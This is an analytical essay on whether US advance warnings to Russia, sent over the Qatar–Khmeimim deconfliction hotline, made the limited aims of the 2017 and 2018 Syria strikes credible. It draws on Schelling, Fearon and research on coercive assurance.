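# Advance warning to Russia and limited aims in the 2017 and 2018 US strikes on Syria

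## Two chemical attacks, two strikes and the Russian forces in Syria

In April 2017 and April 2018, the United States fired cruise missiles at Syrian government sites in response to chemical attacks on rebel-held towns. Syria had been in civil war since 2011. Russia was fighting on the government's side, and its soldiers, aircraft and air defences shared bases and airspace with the Syrian forces that the United States wanted to punish. A missile that killed Russians, or that Russian commanders took for the start of a larger war, could have brought the two biggest nuclear powers into conflict. American planners had to do enough damage to matter to the Syrian government while persuading Russia that the strikes would be limited.

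Neither strike led to a fight with Russia, but it is hard to know how much of that was due to American precautions and how much to Russia's own wish to stay out. The question has recently become relevant to AI policy, because some writers in that field expect rival states to threaten each other's data centres. A state that carried out such a threat would badly want its rival to believe that no more strikes would follow.

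### Russia's stake in Syria

Russian aircraft began bombing in Syria on 30 September 2015, when the government of President Bashar al-Assad was losing ground. They flew mainly from Khmeimim, an air base near the coast, and Russian warships used the port of Tartus. Russia had become Syria's patron, an outside power that protects a state under attack. The United States had already been bombing the jihadist group Islamic State in Syria for a year, so both air forces were now flying over the country. Within weeks, the two countries had agreed on a phone line to prevent accidents.

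Russia had also helped negotiate Syria's chemical disarmament. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a belt of suburbs outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and President Barack Obama threatened to bomb Syria. Russia and the United States averted the strikes that September by negotiating a deal under which Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its stockpile for destruction. Ships carried the last of the declared stock, which had totalled about 1,300 tonnes, out of the country by June 2014. Because Russia had vouched for Syria, any later report of sarin use embarrassed both governments. On the night of the 2017 strike the US secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, said that Russia had been either complicit or incompetent.

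### The attacks and the strikes

The first attack came on 4 April 2017 at Khan Shaykhun, a town in Idlib province, where sarin killed more than eighty people. The Pentagon said US intelligence agencies had traced the attack to aircraft from Shayrat, a Syrian airfield in Homs governorate. The United States struck the airfield three days later. Syria denied responsibility, and Russia said Syrian aircraft had hit a rebel store of chemicals. In October 2017 a joint team from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, found the Syrian government responsible. Russia rejected the finding and in November vetoed an extension of the team's mandate.

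On 7 April 2018, gas killed between forty and fifty people in Douma, the last rebel-held town in Eastern Ghouta. Outsiders could not at first identify the gas, and medics suspected a nerve agent as well as chlorine. That July, the OPCW's fact-finders reported chlorine residues but no nerve agent. In January 2023 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped two cylinders, one of which released chlorine into an apartment building. Russia and Syria again denied the charge. Russian officials said that the White Helmets, a rescue organisation in rebel areas, had staged the scene, and on 13 April 2018 they accused Britain of arranging it to provoke American strikes. After Assad fell in December 2024, survivors in Douma told British reporters that they had been unable to speak freely until then.

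The evidence that the Syrian government carried out both attacks is strong, but most of it emerged after the strikes. In 2018 the allies struck hours before OPCW inspectors were due to begin work in Syria. Any Russian official who believed even part of Moscow's account would have wondered what the Western governments' real aims were.

| | 2017 strike | 2018 strike |
|---|---|---|
| Date (Syrian time) | 7 April | 14 April |
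| States taking part | United States | United States, United Kingdom, France |
| Weapons fired | 59 | 105 |
| Sites | 1 | 3 |
| Russian reaction | Suspended the air-safety agreement with Washington | Condemned the strike and called a Security Council meeting |

The 2018 figures use the US military's count, which treats a storage site and a nearby bunker west of Homs as separate sites. Before the 2017 strike, the United States had never admitted to attacking Assad's forces on purpose, so Moscow had no earlier case by which to judge how far such an attack would go.

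### Why Moscow might have expected more

American presidents and their officials had wanted Assad gone for years. Obama called on him to step aside in August 2011. On 30 March 2017 the US ambassador to the United Nations, Nikki Haley, said that removing him was no longer a priority, which must have looked to Moscow like a change of policy. After the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun five days later, Haley, Tillerson and other senior officials gave differing accounts of whether the United States now sought a new government in Syria. On 11 April the G7 foreign ministers agreed that any peace settlement required Assad's departure. Within a few days, Russia had therefore heard US officials state a narrow military purpose and a much wider political wish.

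In September 2020 President Donald Trump himself said of Assad, "I would have rather taken him out," and said that his defence secretary, Jim Mattis, had been against it. A remark made three years later is weak evidence of what the government had planned in 2017, but it suggests that a Russian analyst who worried about wider US aims at the time had some reason to.

In March 2011 the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians from the forces of Muammar Gaddafi, and Russia abstained instead of vetoing. NATO aircraft kept bombing until October, when rebels captured and killed Gaddafi. That month Russia vetoed a resolution on Syria, and its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that it could not consider Syria apart from the Libyan experience.

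A second lesson from Libya concerned American promises. Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 after repeatedly asking for assurances that the United States would not press for his removal. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, says that Washington "arguably" went back on those assurances in 2011. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to political scientist Reid Pauly's book on coercion, says more bluntly that it reneged.

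The parallel with Syria is limited. Gaddafi had no patron with troops in Libya, and he faced a rebel army that could win with foreign air support, whereas Assad was winning by April 2017. But the Libyan operation also began with a purpose that Moscow could accept, and that purpose expanded during the bombing. An American statement that the aims in Syria were narrow could not rule out a similar expansion there.

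### What makes a promise of restraint believable

An assurance here is a promise that a strike will not grow into a wider attack, and limited aims are goals that stop short of defeating or overthrowing the state under attack. The problem of assurance is that an attacker has reason to make this promise whether or not it is honest. If Washington had been planning a long air campaign to bring Assad down, it would still have called the first salvo limited, because a Russia that believed this would not have used its air defences while American crews prepared the second.

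The classic treatment is in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling pointed out that a threat works by giving somebody a choice. "One more step and I shoot" is of no use unless the other person also believes that standing still will keep him alive. Another chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, adds that the victim "may have to be assured of what is not wanted". In Syria, if the official American account was true, the United States did not want Assad's removal.

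Schelling also separated deterrence from what he called compellence. A state deters by drawing a line and waiting, and the longer it waits, the clearer it becomes that it will leave alone those who stay behind the line. Compelling usually requires the state to start doing something and continue until the other side gives way, so onlookers must guess where it means to stop. His example was an imagined Western expedition to relieve Budapest during the Hungarian uprising of 1956. If the Soviets had given ground, the expedition's goal might have grown from Budapest to all of Hungary, "and after Hungary, what?"

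The Pentagon described the 2017 strike as deterrence, which fits its message to Assad not to use chemical weapons again. But to a Russian officer watching the missiles on radar, it shared a troubling feature of compellence, because the attack was already under way and only the attacker knew where it would stop. Schelling thought a state could build limits into the design of such an operation, though this would take a lot of design work and spoken assurances too. He also warned that starting a campaign brings surprises and tempts a government to change its aims partway through. A government can therefore abandon a promise of limited aims within days, even if the promise was sincere.

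American strength makes the difficulty worse. Cebul and colleagues argue that a strong state's threats are easy to believe but its promises of restraint are not, because it could so easily make further demands. They argue that a record of having stopped before makes such promises more believable. They tested this in March 2018 by asking 1,028 Americans to advise on an invented crisis in 2025, in which China demands that Washington recognise its claim to islands under Japanese administration. The survey randomly varied whether China or the United States was the stronger side in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam or gone back for further concessions.

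On five-point scales, a stronger China raised belief in the threat by about 0.4 points and lowered belief in the assurance by about 0.2. A record of keeping the bargain raised belief in the assurance by about a third of a point without weakening the threat, and it made respondents roughly 13 percent less willing to resist. These effects are modest, and the record alone accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in answers on assurance. The respondents were also ordinary Americans considering imaginary islands, so their answers are a limited guide to how the Russian General Staff thinks. Still, the direction of the effects fits the Syrian case, since the United States had no record of hitting Assad's forces and then stopping before the 2017 strike, but had one by 2018. Cebul and colleagues accept that a single dramatic act can be enough to establish a reputation.

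Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls the wider problem the assurance dilemma. The steps that a government takes to make its threat frightening also make its promise not to carry out the threat harder to believe. The survey suggests that the dilemma is somewhat less severe, because a good record strengthened the promise without weakening the threat. *When Do Threats Work?* adds two complications that closely fit Syria. First, a government that makes many demands at once may go on punishing after the target has met one of them, and Washington wanted much more from Assad than an end to gas attacks. The remedy is to tie each punishment to a single demand, and a strike that answered only a chemical attack would be an attempt to do so. Second, when there are several attackers, each may decide for itself when to stop. This became relevant in 2018, when France and Britain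 joined with their own missiles.

Whether Russia should have believed that a strike was limited depends on how much the United States would have lost by lying. A costly signal is an act that a state with wider aims would find damaging or awkward to imitate. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that the signal has to hurt only a dishonest sender. He thinks reassurance is harder than showing resolve, partly because reassuring gestures tend to expose even honest states to danger. Warning Russia of a strike, for example, gives up surprise and puts missiles and ships at some risk whatever the attacker intends. The other side also cannot easily tell which issue motivated a hostile act. If the United States had wanted to remove Assad, it would have had good reason to say that it cared only about chemical weapons, an issue on which Russia could tolerate giving way.

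*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways of making a signal costly. Leaders can tie their hands, by committing themselves so publicly that voters will punish them for going back on it, or sink costs, by paying up front for something like a mobilisation. Sunk costs do little to signal restraint. Moscow can infer from an expensive fleet off the Syrian coast that the United States can hit hard, but not when it will stop. A public announcement that the operation is over works better, because a president who fires again the next day has to explain why, although another gas attack would give him a reason.

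Accounts of the two strikes often confuse deconfliction, pre-notification and coordination. Deconfliction means exchanging enough information for two militaries to avoid hitting each other by mistake, without cooperating. Pre-notification goes further, with one state telling another that a strike is coming. Coordination would mean planning or agreeing on targets together, which Washington denied doing with Russia in both years. In 2017 the Pentagon said that it had notified Russian forces in advance over the phone line. In 2018 the US military said that it had cleared airspace but had neither named targets nor pre-notified Russia. Clearing airspace can protect Russian pilots during a strike, but it leaves their commanders uncertain about what the United States will do afterwards.

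The theory mostly deals with two parties. Yoder allows that a state may threaten and reassure at the same time, but he has in mind one state doing both to the same rival. In Syria, the United States wanted to frighten Damascus and keep Moscow calm, but both governments saw the same strikes and talked to each other. If Washington left Assad unsure what might come next, Russia would be unsure too, and Russia could pass on to Assad any promise firm enough to reassure it. Some observers believe that Russia passed on the 2017 warning, and that Syrian crews used the time to fly aircraft out of Shayrat.

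## How the US-Russian deconfliction line worked

At the end of September 2015, a Russian three-star general walked into the US defence attaché's office in Baghdad and demanded that American aircraft stop flying over Syria. They kept flying, Russia began bombing, and within three weeks the two defence ministries had agreed on rules to keep their pilots apart. *Collision Avoidance* (Weiss and Ng, 2019) bases its account of these events on interviews with US officials and on published American and Russian material. Most of what outsiders know about the deconfliction line comes from Americans, which matters when the two sides disagree about who called whom.

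### The memorandum of October 2015

The ministries signed a memorandum of understanding on 20 October. According to the Pentagon, the memorandum required aircrews to behave professionally at all times, set the radio frequencies they would use, established a phone line on the ground and created a working group to deal with implementation problems. It covered drones as well as crewed aircraft. *US, Russia sign Syrian airspace agreement*, published by Inside Defense, quotes the Pentagon press secretary, Peter Cook, calling the phone line "a backup". Pilots who kept to the rules would seldom need to talk to each other.

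The United States agreed to keep the text secret at Russia's request. Cook therefore would not say how far apart the aircraft had to stay, only that anything threatening or hostile could count as a violation. According to Interfax's *Communication, mutual aid channels to be established* (2015), Russia's deputy defence minister, Anatoly Antonov, said that the channels would stay open around the clock, that the two militaries would help each other in critical situations, and that Washington would pass the rules on to its coalition partners. The Pentagon's statement does not mention mutual help.

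The Pentagon was more open about what the memorandum left out. It did not set up zones of cooperation or provide for sharing intelligence or information about targets. One reason was that Congress had banned military cooperation with Russia in the defence act for fiscal year 2015 and renewed the ban every year. The act for fiscal year 2019, passed after both strikes on Syria, was the first to state that the ban did not cover talks meant to reduce the risk of conflict.

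Moscow had wanted more, and President Vladimir Putin complained that October that his officials had asked the Americans where the terrorists were, then where Russia should not bomb, and had received no answer to either question. Antonov called the memorandum "purely military-technical" and repeated that the US-led coalition was using force in Syria illegally. Neither government had to accept the other's presence to sign. The agreement rested on a shared wish to avoid collisions, which both could maintain despite a great deal of political hostility.

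### A call from Qatar

The American end of the line was in the air operations centre at Al Udeid air base in Qatar. It was a black telephone labelled "Russia phone" in a small room with two workstations, according to Proto Thema's *How one phone line keeps US, Russia from fighting in Syria* (2017). Four American service members who spoke Russian at or near native level staffed it. The Russian end was at Khmeimim air base.

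Either side made a routine call when its planners saw that an operation might bring its aircraft or bombs close to the other side's forces. A senior officer, usually a colonel, started the call, and a linguist spoke in Russian. When announcing an air strike, the Americans might give its location as a distance from the centre of a nearby city. The officers at Khmeimim could then keep their own aircraft out of the way, warn people on the ground, or reply that friendly troops were in the area. They could also object to the strike but could not veto it.

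The Russians also called the Americans. Major General David Nahom, a senior officer at Al Udeid, told The Washington Times (2017) that they would say they were about to strike a certain place and ask whether the Americans had "any friendlies" there. He estimated that there were 15 to 20 calls a day. Two months earlier, American officials had told Reuters reporters visiting the station that there were 10 to 12 a day, according to VOA's *As Syria War Tightens, US-Russian Military Hotlines Hum*. Both figures date from after the first strike on Syria, when forces backed by the two powers were converging on the Euphrates valley, but the line was already in daily use before the strike.

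Both militaries had good radar coverage of most of Syria, so an officer who was told on a call that a flight would stay east of a certain town could soon see whether it did. Ground forces were much harder to follow, because dozens of armed groups were fighting and nobody had a complete picture of where they were.

In the early summer of 2017, Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, who commanded the Russian forces in Syria, told the coalition's commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, to evacuate the small American base at al-Tanf within 48 hours or face attack. Zarudnitsky had called at night without arranging it first, so a young airman on duty in Qatar had to interpret. Townsend asked whether they were going to talk or fight, and Zarudnitsky said he preferred to talk.

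Townsend concluded that he needed interpreters in the room so he could mute the phone and ask them what the other man really meant. He set up a separate cell for ground operations under Robert Hamilton, a US Army colonel, who describes the episode in the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022). Officers had originally set up the line to discuss altitudes and locations, but within two years a Russian general was using it to deliver an ultimatum.

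### The channel between the two top generals

The Obama administration at first wanted to leave contacts with the Russian defence ministry to middle-ranking officials. That changed in November 2015, when Turkey, a NATO member, shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the Syrian border. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, that the United States would do whatever was necessary to defend itself. Weiss and Ng believe that this helped deter a rash Russian move against coalition aircraft in the weeks that followed. This is plausible, though Russia's quarrel was with Turkey and it may never have planned such a move.

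The two men did not meet to discuss Syria until February 2017, when the Trump administration relaxed limits imposed on high-level contacts after Russia's annexation of Crimea. Two more links ranked between their channel and the phone in Qatar. One connected the coalition's commander to his Russian counterpart at Khmeimim, and the other connected three-star officers on the two general staffs.

Disputes that the colonels failed to settle could therefore go to more senior officers. In September 2017 Russian aircraft bombed a position where coalition advisers were working with the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), the Kurdish-led alliance that Washington backed against Islamic State. American officers had tried and failed to prevent the attack through the deconfliction line. A spokesman for Dunford told The Globe Post (2017) that Gerasimov then told Dunford by phone that Russian pilots had been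 chasing Islamic State fighters across the Euphrates. The generals agreed to leave ground deconfliction to their regional commanders. Meanwhile, the Americans hinted in messages to the Russians that another strike on the SDF could mean direct combat between the two countries.

The colonels in Qatar could explain where American troops were, and Dunford could add what the United States would do if somebody attacked them. After Dunford and Gerasimov met in Helsinki in June 2018, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) announced that both had agreed to keep the details private "in accordance with past practice". Privacy let each of them make threats or concessions without having to defend them at home.

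### The raid near Deir ez-Zor

In June 2016 Russian aircraft attacked the garrison at al-Tanf with cluster munitions. American officers immediately phoned the Russians to ask them to stop, but Russian planes struck again ninety minutes later, Weiss and Ng recount. On 17 September the Russians needed to stop an attack by American, British, Danish and Australian aircraft near Deir ez-Zor, a city in eastern Syria where a government garrison was under siege. The commanders of the operation thought the target was an Islamic State position, but the men they hit were almost certainly on the government's side. US investigators, who had only overhead images, could confirm fifteen deaths, while the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, put the toll at 80 or more.

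The coalition had told Russia beforehand where it was going to bomb, which military officials described to CNN (2016) as unprecedented. Brigadier General Richard Coe, who led the US inquiry, said at a briefing that it did so because a large group of aircraft would be flying in an area where the coalition had not operated before, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces*. But the American caller said the target was nine kilometres south of the city's airfield, when it was nine kilometres south of the city. This mistake may explain why nobody at Khmeimim objected before the strike.

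About half an hour into the raid, the Russians called to say that the bombs were hitting Syrian troops. Their usual contact was away from the phone. According to *US-led Coalition Blames Human Error in Strike on Syria-aligned Forces* (Coe, 2016), the colonel who answered offered to take a message, but the Russians declined and hung up. They then called back and stayed on the line until their contact was found, which took 27 minutes. Aircraft carried out fifteen more strikes in that time. The coalition stopped its attack once the message got through.

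U.S. Air Forces Central Command's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016) attributes the delay to Russian officials who were waiting for a familiar counterpart. The Russians were partly responsible, since they had urgent information and would not give it to the man who answered the phone. Daily contact had taught them whom to trust on the American side, and this slowed them down in an emergency. But the Americans had also let the exchange depend on one person, and then took nearly half an hour to find him.

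Coe also said that because the coalition had called first, the Russians knew whom to ring when things went wrong, and that more men would have died if the Russians had not called. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, the US air commander in the region, ordered more use of the line and told his staff to make sure critical information reached whoever was available.

Over the next ten weeks, the Americans gave Russia the locations of planned strikes about five times a month, according to a US official cited in *Russia Repeatedly Given Advanced Notice of Coalition Airstrikes* (Babb, 2016). The official called these cases "exceptional". The strikes targeted Islamic State, which Russia had no wish to protect, but the notices gave officers at both ends of the line some practice with advance warning before the United States attacked the Syrian government in April 2017.

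The diplomatic damage from the raid far outweighed the improvements to the phone procedures. Russia and Syria said the raid was deliberate, and two days later the Syrian government declared an end to the ceasefire that Washington and Moscow had negotiated. In early October a Russian military spokesman warned that air-defence crews who saw a threat to Syrian troops would probably have no time to use the hotline to ask where the missiles were going or who had fired them. He was trying to deter an American attack on Assad's forces, but he was right about the timing. A cruise missile may reach its target before two colonels speaking through an interpreter have finished discussing it, so a message meant to reassure air-defence crews has to arrive before the launch.

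### Suspensions that left the phone working

After the United States struck Shayrat in April 2017, Russia said it was suspending the memorandum and would withdraw from the line. The Pentagon, which had publicly praised the line for a year and a half, stopped discussing whether it still worked. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Colonel John Dorrian, a coalition spokesman, said that talking about the line had not been productive. General Joseph Votel, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, would say only that he was still confident about deconfliction.

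Weiss and Ng write that Russia announced suspensions several times but that the line "has never actually been shut down". Their evidence comes mainly from the American side and does not show how often anyone called in the weeks after Shayrat. By 18 May at the latest, officers were making calls about a serious incident. In April, Russia certainly stopped publicly adhering to the agreement, and the Americans stopped being open about it.

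The incident in May began when a convoy of militiamen fighting for the Syrian government moved towards al-Tanf. American and Russian officers spoke by phone several times, and the Russians tried to halt the convoy, according to Military Times' *US increases use of deconfliction hotline with Russia amid pending operation* (2017). The convoy kept going. American aircraft flew over it as a show of force, fired warning shots and then destroyed two of its vehicles. The Russians had apparently understood the calls but could not make the militia obey, so a Russian promise to restrain allied forces was reliable only to the extent that Russia controlled them.

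The next suspension came a month later. On 18 June, forces loyal to Assad attacked a town held by the SDF south of Tabqa. Coalition aircraft made a show of force, and coalition officers called the Russians to ask for calm. A few hours later a Syrian Su-22 dropped bombs near SDF fighters, and an American F-18 shot it down, the first time since 1999 that the United States had downed a crewed aircraft. The pilots of two Russian fighter jets watched from above, and the pilot of an American F-22 watched from higher up.

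Moscow claimed that the coalition had not used the line before shooting down the Syrian jet. It suspended the memorandum again and announced that its air defences would treat coalition aircraft west of the Euphrates as targets. Yet Dunford said the next day that the link between Qatar and the Russians in Syria was "still ongoing", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Pentagon Still Communicating With Russia After American Downing of Syrian Jet*. He also said that the two countries needed to "re-establish" deconfliction. So the line still worked, but American commanders could no longer be sure that Russia would follow the rules they used it to apply.

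American aircraft continued to fly west of the river, and Russia did not shoot at them. By August the two sides were speaking roughly a dozen times a day and negotiating an extension of the dividing line between their ground forces. Officers often called this boundary on the map a "deconfliction line" too.

Suspending the memorandum seems to have been a low-risk form of protest. Russia could show anger at a US attack on its Syrian ally's base or aircraft while keeping its own pilots informed about coalition flights. Cutting the line for good would have been a much more worrying sign, because it would have endangered Russian crews. US officials therefore had to find out whether the Russians were still answering the phone before deciding how seriously to take an announced suspension.

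### The fight near Khasham

The deconfliction line's deadliest test came on the evening of 7 February 2018, two months before the second strike on Syria. Several hundred fighters with tanks and artillery attacked an SDF position near Khasham, in Deir ez-Zor province, where American special forces were present. Many of the attackers were Russians working for the Wagner Group, a private military company with ties to the Kremlin.

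The coalition had watched this force gather for a week and had reminded Russian officers over the line that coalition troops were there. When the shelling began, the Americans called the Russians at once and approved air strikes only after those calls, Harrigian said in CENTCOM's *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018). The strikes lasted more than three hours, and US officials first estimated about a hundred dead. Two months later Mike Pompeo, soon to be secretary of state, told senators that "a couple hundred Russians" had died (quoted in Turnham, 2018, *What is the US-Russian hotline being used as possible Syria strike looms?*).

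Harrigian described the calls as professional throughout. Weiss and Ng are more critical, noting that Russian officers dismissed repeated warnings and that further requests during the battle achieved nothing. According to the US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, the Russians had said that they had no forces there. Weiss and Ng say that this may have been a lie or that the officers at Khmeimim may not have known what Wagner was doing, and that it is impossible to tell which from public evidence.

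The line probably made the battle less dangerous, though it did not prevent it. Once Russian officers had denied any connection with the attackers, American commanders could bomb the attackers without openly attacking the Russian military, and Moscow could accept the losses without admitting that they required a response. Hamilton, writing for the Stanley Center, takes Khasham as proof that Russia stops when it meets a clear American interest and the will to defend it. That may be right, but Russia could also disown the dead, and it is hard to separate the effect of that from the effect of American resolve.

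In March 2018 Mattis said that Russian mercenaries east of the Euphrates had again been moving forward, but had pulled back after Dunford spoke to Gerasimov.

### What daily use made possible

Calls from the Americans in Qatar were a routine part of the working day at Khmeimim, so they were likely less alarming than calls on a line used only in emergencies. A Russian officer who heard that American weapons were about to enter a particular area of airspace would probably start by asking where and when. He knew the callers' voices and how the Americans described locations. The interpreters had spent months listening to the same counterparts and could often tell what a Russian officer meant beyond his literal words.

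Frequent calls also helped each side judge how far to trust the other. Radar confirmed or contradicted most statements about aircraft within minutes, and each accurate statement gave the listener some reason to act on the next. But neither side was always reliable. The Americans had given the wrong location at Deir ez-Zor. The Russians sometimes used the line to apply pressure. In the autumn of 2017, as they tried to stop the SDF from advancing down the Euphrates, they would call to say that they were about to hit Islamic State at a spot where American officers knew there were SDF fighters. The Americans would ask them to cancel, but the Russians usually bombed anyway, just in front of the advancing troops. Hamilton's colleagues called these "dirt strikes".

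Accurate warning was good evidence that Washington did not want to kill Russians, but even a perfect record of it would have been weak evidence that Washington would leave Assad in power. A United States with wider aims would also have wanted to avoid hitting Russians, and would have called the Russian base at Khmeimim for that reason. A Russian officer could check that a missile had followed the announced route, but not that the United States would keep a promise to fire no more the next week.

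The memorandum also did not bind either side to anything beyond safe flying. Its secrecy helped the two militaries keep talking while their governments traded insults, but it also prevented voters and allies from seeing when either side had broken the agreement. Fearon argues that leaders need an audience to tie their hands. An American general could tell his Russian counterpart in private what a strike was meant to achieve, and the president could abandon that aim the next morning without having to explain himself to anyone outside the two governments.

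## What Russia was told before each strike

American officers in Qatar phoned the Russians to warn them before the United States struck Shayrat airfield, because Russians were stationed there. The Pentagon's spokesman, Captain Jeff Davis, said Russians were at the base that night, according to BuzzFeed News' *The US Launched Airstrikes Against Syria*. Satellite pictures from 2016 had shown at least a dozen Russian attack helicopters using the base, and videos posted online suggested that the Russian and Syrian armies worked closely together there. American planners could aim at hangars and fuel stores and away from Russian quarters, but they could not know where every Russian would be at 3:40 in the morning.

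In 2018, American generals insisted that they had told the Russians much less than in 2017. The US ambassador in Moscow, the French defence minister and the Russian foreign minister each described the April 2018 contacts differently, and some of the differences have never been resolved.

### The calls before Shayrat

The best evidence on timing is a New York Times chronology that the Star Tribune ran as *Minute by minute*. According to the chronology, American officers at Al Udeid started warning the Russians of an imminent strike on the airfield at 7:10 p.m. Washington time. The Pentagon put the strike at about 8:40 p.m., so the Russians had roughly ninety minutes' warning.

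The length of the notice depends on whether the missiles were launched or landed at 8:40 p.m. Washington time. The chronology has the two destroyers firing at 8:40, which would make the notice before impact longer. But *Russian Air Defense and the US Strike on Al-Shayrat* reports that the Russian defence ministry timed the attack at 03:42 to 03:56 Moscow time, which is 8:42 to 8:56 p.m. in Washington. BuzzFeed News also reports that the Pentagon had confirmed the strikes by nine. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 880 kilometres an hour and could not have covered the distance in a few minutes, so 8:40 was almost certainly the time of the first impacts. The Pentagon's statement gives the local time as 4:40 a.m., but Syria was seven hours ahead of Washington, so it was 3:40 there. Anyone who works from the Pentagon's local time will overstate the notice by an hour.

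One Russian military writer put the ships about 1,100 kilometres from the Syrian coast. At that distance they would have fired at around 7:20 or 7:25 p.m., ten or fifteen minutes after the first call, or later if they were closer. Either way, the Russians at Khmeimim probably had the warning before the missiles were launched, and certainly well before any came near Syria.

The 7:10 call may not have been the first hint. Davis said there had been several conversations with the Russians that Thursday, all through the usual channel, but would not describe them. The morning after the strike, The Intercept (2017) reported that a witness had told a BBC journalist about a convoy of Russian vehicles leaving the base the day before the strike. The call came at 2:10 a.m. on 7 April in Syria, so a convoy that left on the 6th would have moved before it. This is a single second-hand report that gives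 no departure time, and Russian officers could also have been reacting to the news, since Tillerson had told reporters on Thursday afternoon that the government was considering "an appropriate response". The evidence supports about ninety minutes of explicit warning, with perhaps several hours of looser signals before it.

Tillerson's answers at a briefing that night made the matter less clear. When a reporter asked whether Trump had spoken to Putin before the attack, Tillerson replied that there had been no discussions or prior contacts with Moscow. Asked again, he said he meant the political leadership, and that the armed forces had followed their deconfliction agreements "in coordinating this particular attack", although the US government denied coordinating with Russia. When a third reporter pressed him, he said that the United States had sought no approval from Moscow "or at any other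 level", according to the White House (2017) transcript. H. R. McMaster, the national security adviser, added that the purpose of deconfliction was to reduce the chance of Russian casualties, not to get permission.

Nobody seriously disputes the 2017 notice, because Russia confirmed it the next day, according to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Told Russia About Syria Raid in Advance* (2017). A colonel at Khmeimim heard about the strike, the first deliberate American one on Assad's forces, before many American diplomats did. Russia was also better informed than many US allies. The White House told Israel and Jordan beforehand, but important allies said earlier on Thursday that they knew of no imminent attack, and only a handful of State Department officials knew the timing.

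Fear of killing Russians was reason enough to call, but the call was also some evidence that US aims were limited. If the United States had meant to destroy the Syrian air force over the following week, giving ninety minutes' notice of the first strike would have badly hurt the campaign, because Syrian pilots at every base could have begun to scatter their aircraft. The United States had much less to lose by giving notice if it wanted to hit one airfield once.

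### Conflicting accounts of April 2018

Dunford and Mattis met reporters about an hour after the 2018 missiles landed. According to the transcript of CNN's *Don Lemon Tonight* (2018), Dunford said the military had used its normal deconfliction channels to work through "the airspace issue" but had not coordinated the strikes with the Russians or notified them in advance. When reporters raised the point twice more, he said that clearing the airspace was the only communication specifically associated with the operation before the missiles struck, and that nobody had given the Russians any targets. He said the message had gone out from the operations centre in Qatar, where such information passed every day and night, and he thought the Russians "may not have found anything unusual" in it.

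The next morning Lieutenant General Kenneth McKenzie, the director of the Joint Staff, repeated that the United States had not coordinated with Russia or made any agreements with it. He said that whatever the Americans did share with the Russians was "carefully metered out" (U.S. Department of Defense, *Department of Defense Press Briefing by Pentagon Chief Spokesperson Dana W. White*, 2018).

The US ambassador to Russia, Jon Huntsman, described the contact in more cooperative terms. *US Contacted Russia Before Striking Syria to Avoid Casualities* (2018), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the United States had "communicated with the Russian Federation" before it acted, to reduce the danger of Russian or civilian casualties. On a call with unnamed American officials that afternoon, an Associated Press reporter said this seemed to differ from Dunford's account.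 One official replied that the government had been engaged with "appropriate authorities in Moscow" and had advised Russia to take its own steps to avoid casualties. Later in the call, when another reporter asked about the French, the answer was that "all that was done" was to use the existing deconfliction channel, and that nobody had warned the Russians about targets. Both answers are in the White House's *Background Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Syria* (2018), and they are hard to reconcile.

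Gulf Times quoted the French defence minister, Florence Parly, as saying that France did not want a confrontation and had therefore, with its allies, "ensured the Russians were warned beforehand". But a source in the French presidency told Reuters that Macron had not mentioned the coming strike when he spoke to Putin on Friday, and that the deconfliction contacts took place once the operation was under way. Mediapart's *France warns more strikes will meet any further use of chemical arms*, which carries the Reuters report, adds that Parly was referring to these contacts when she spoke of a warning.

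Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said on 20 April that generals on the two sides, and Russian representatives and the coalition's leadership, had been in touch before the strike. "They were informed about where our red lines are," he said, including geographical ones, and he added that the results showed the allies had not crossed them. The Daily Beast has the longest version of the quotation. UAWire's *Lavrov* reports that the contacts came after Gerasimov publicly threatened to respond if an attack harmed Russian servicemen. An Associated Press report, printed as Business Standard's *Russia*, paraphrases Lavrov as saying that the Americans had sought out Moscow's positions, but its quotations from him show only that Russia supplied them.

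### What fits together and what does not

The two French accounts can be reconciled. McKenzie said that all the missiles landed within a minute or two of 4 a.m. Syrian time, but that tankers and intelligence aircraft had started taking off several hours earlier, and that the busiest period began about two hours before impact. A call made after the first tanker took off could therefore have come after the operation had begun, as the presidency source said, and still well before the strike, as Parly said. *Russian reactions to the air raids on Syria*, from the Polish research institute OSW, also reports that Russia heard about the attack shortly before it happened, through military channels and without being told the specific targets. None of the public accounts gives the time of the warning, so Russia could have had anything from minutes to a few hours of notice in 2018.

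Lavrov and Dunford do not directly contradict each other, because Lavrov was describing what Russia told the coalition and Dunford was describing what the United States told Russia. The Russians could have named places to avoid, and the Americans could have listened and then chosen their targets without telling the Russians what they were. Dunford limited his statement to communications "specifically associated with this operation", so such a conversation could have taken place earlier in the week. When a reporter asked him whether he had spoken to Gerasimov, he talked about target selection and airspace instead. McKenzie, asked the same question the next day, said that he would not discuss any conversation the chairman "may or may not have had".

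Lavrov's evidence for his claim is thin, though. The Russian defence ministry announced that no Western missile had entered the zone of the air defences protecting Tartus and Khmeimim, as AFP reported in Emirates 24/7's *Strikes on Syria did not hit areas near Russian bases* (2018). This would be expected if Lavrov's account were true, but American planners would have avoided the zone without being asked, since they had watched Russian aircraft use Khmeimim for two and a half years.

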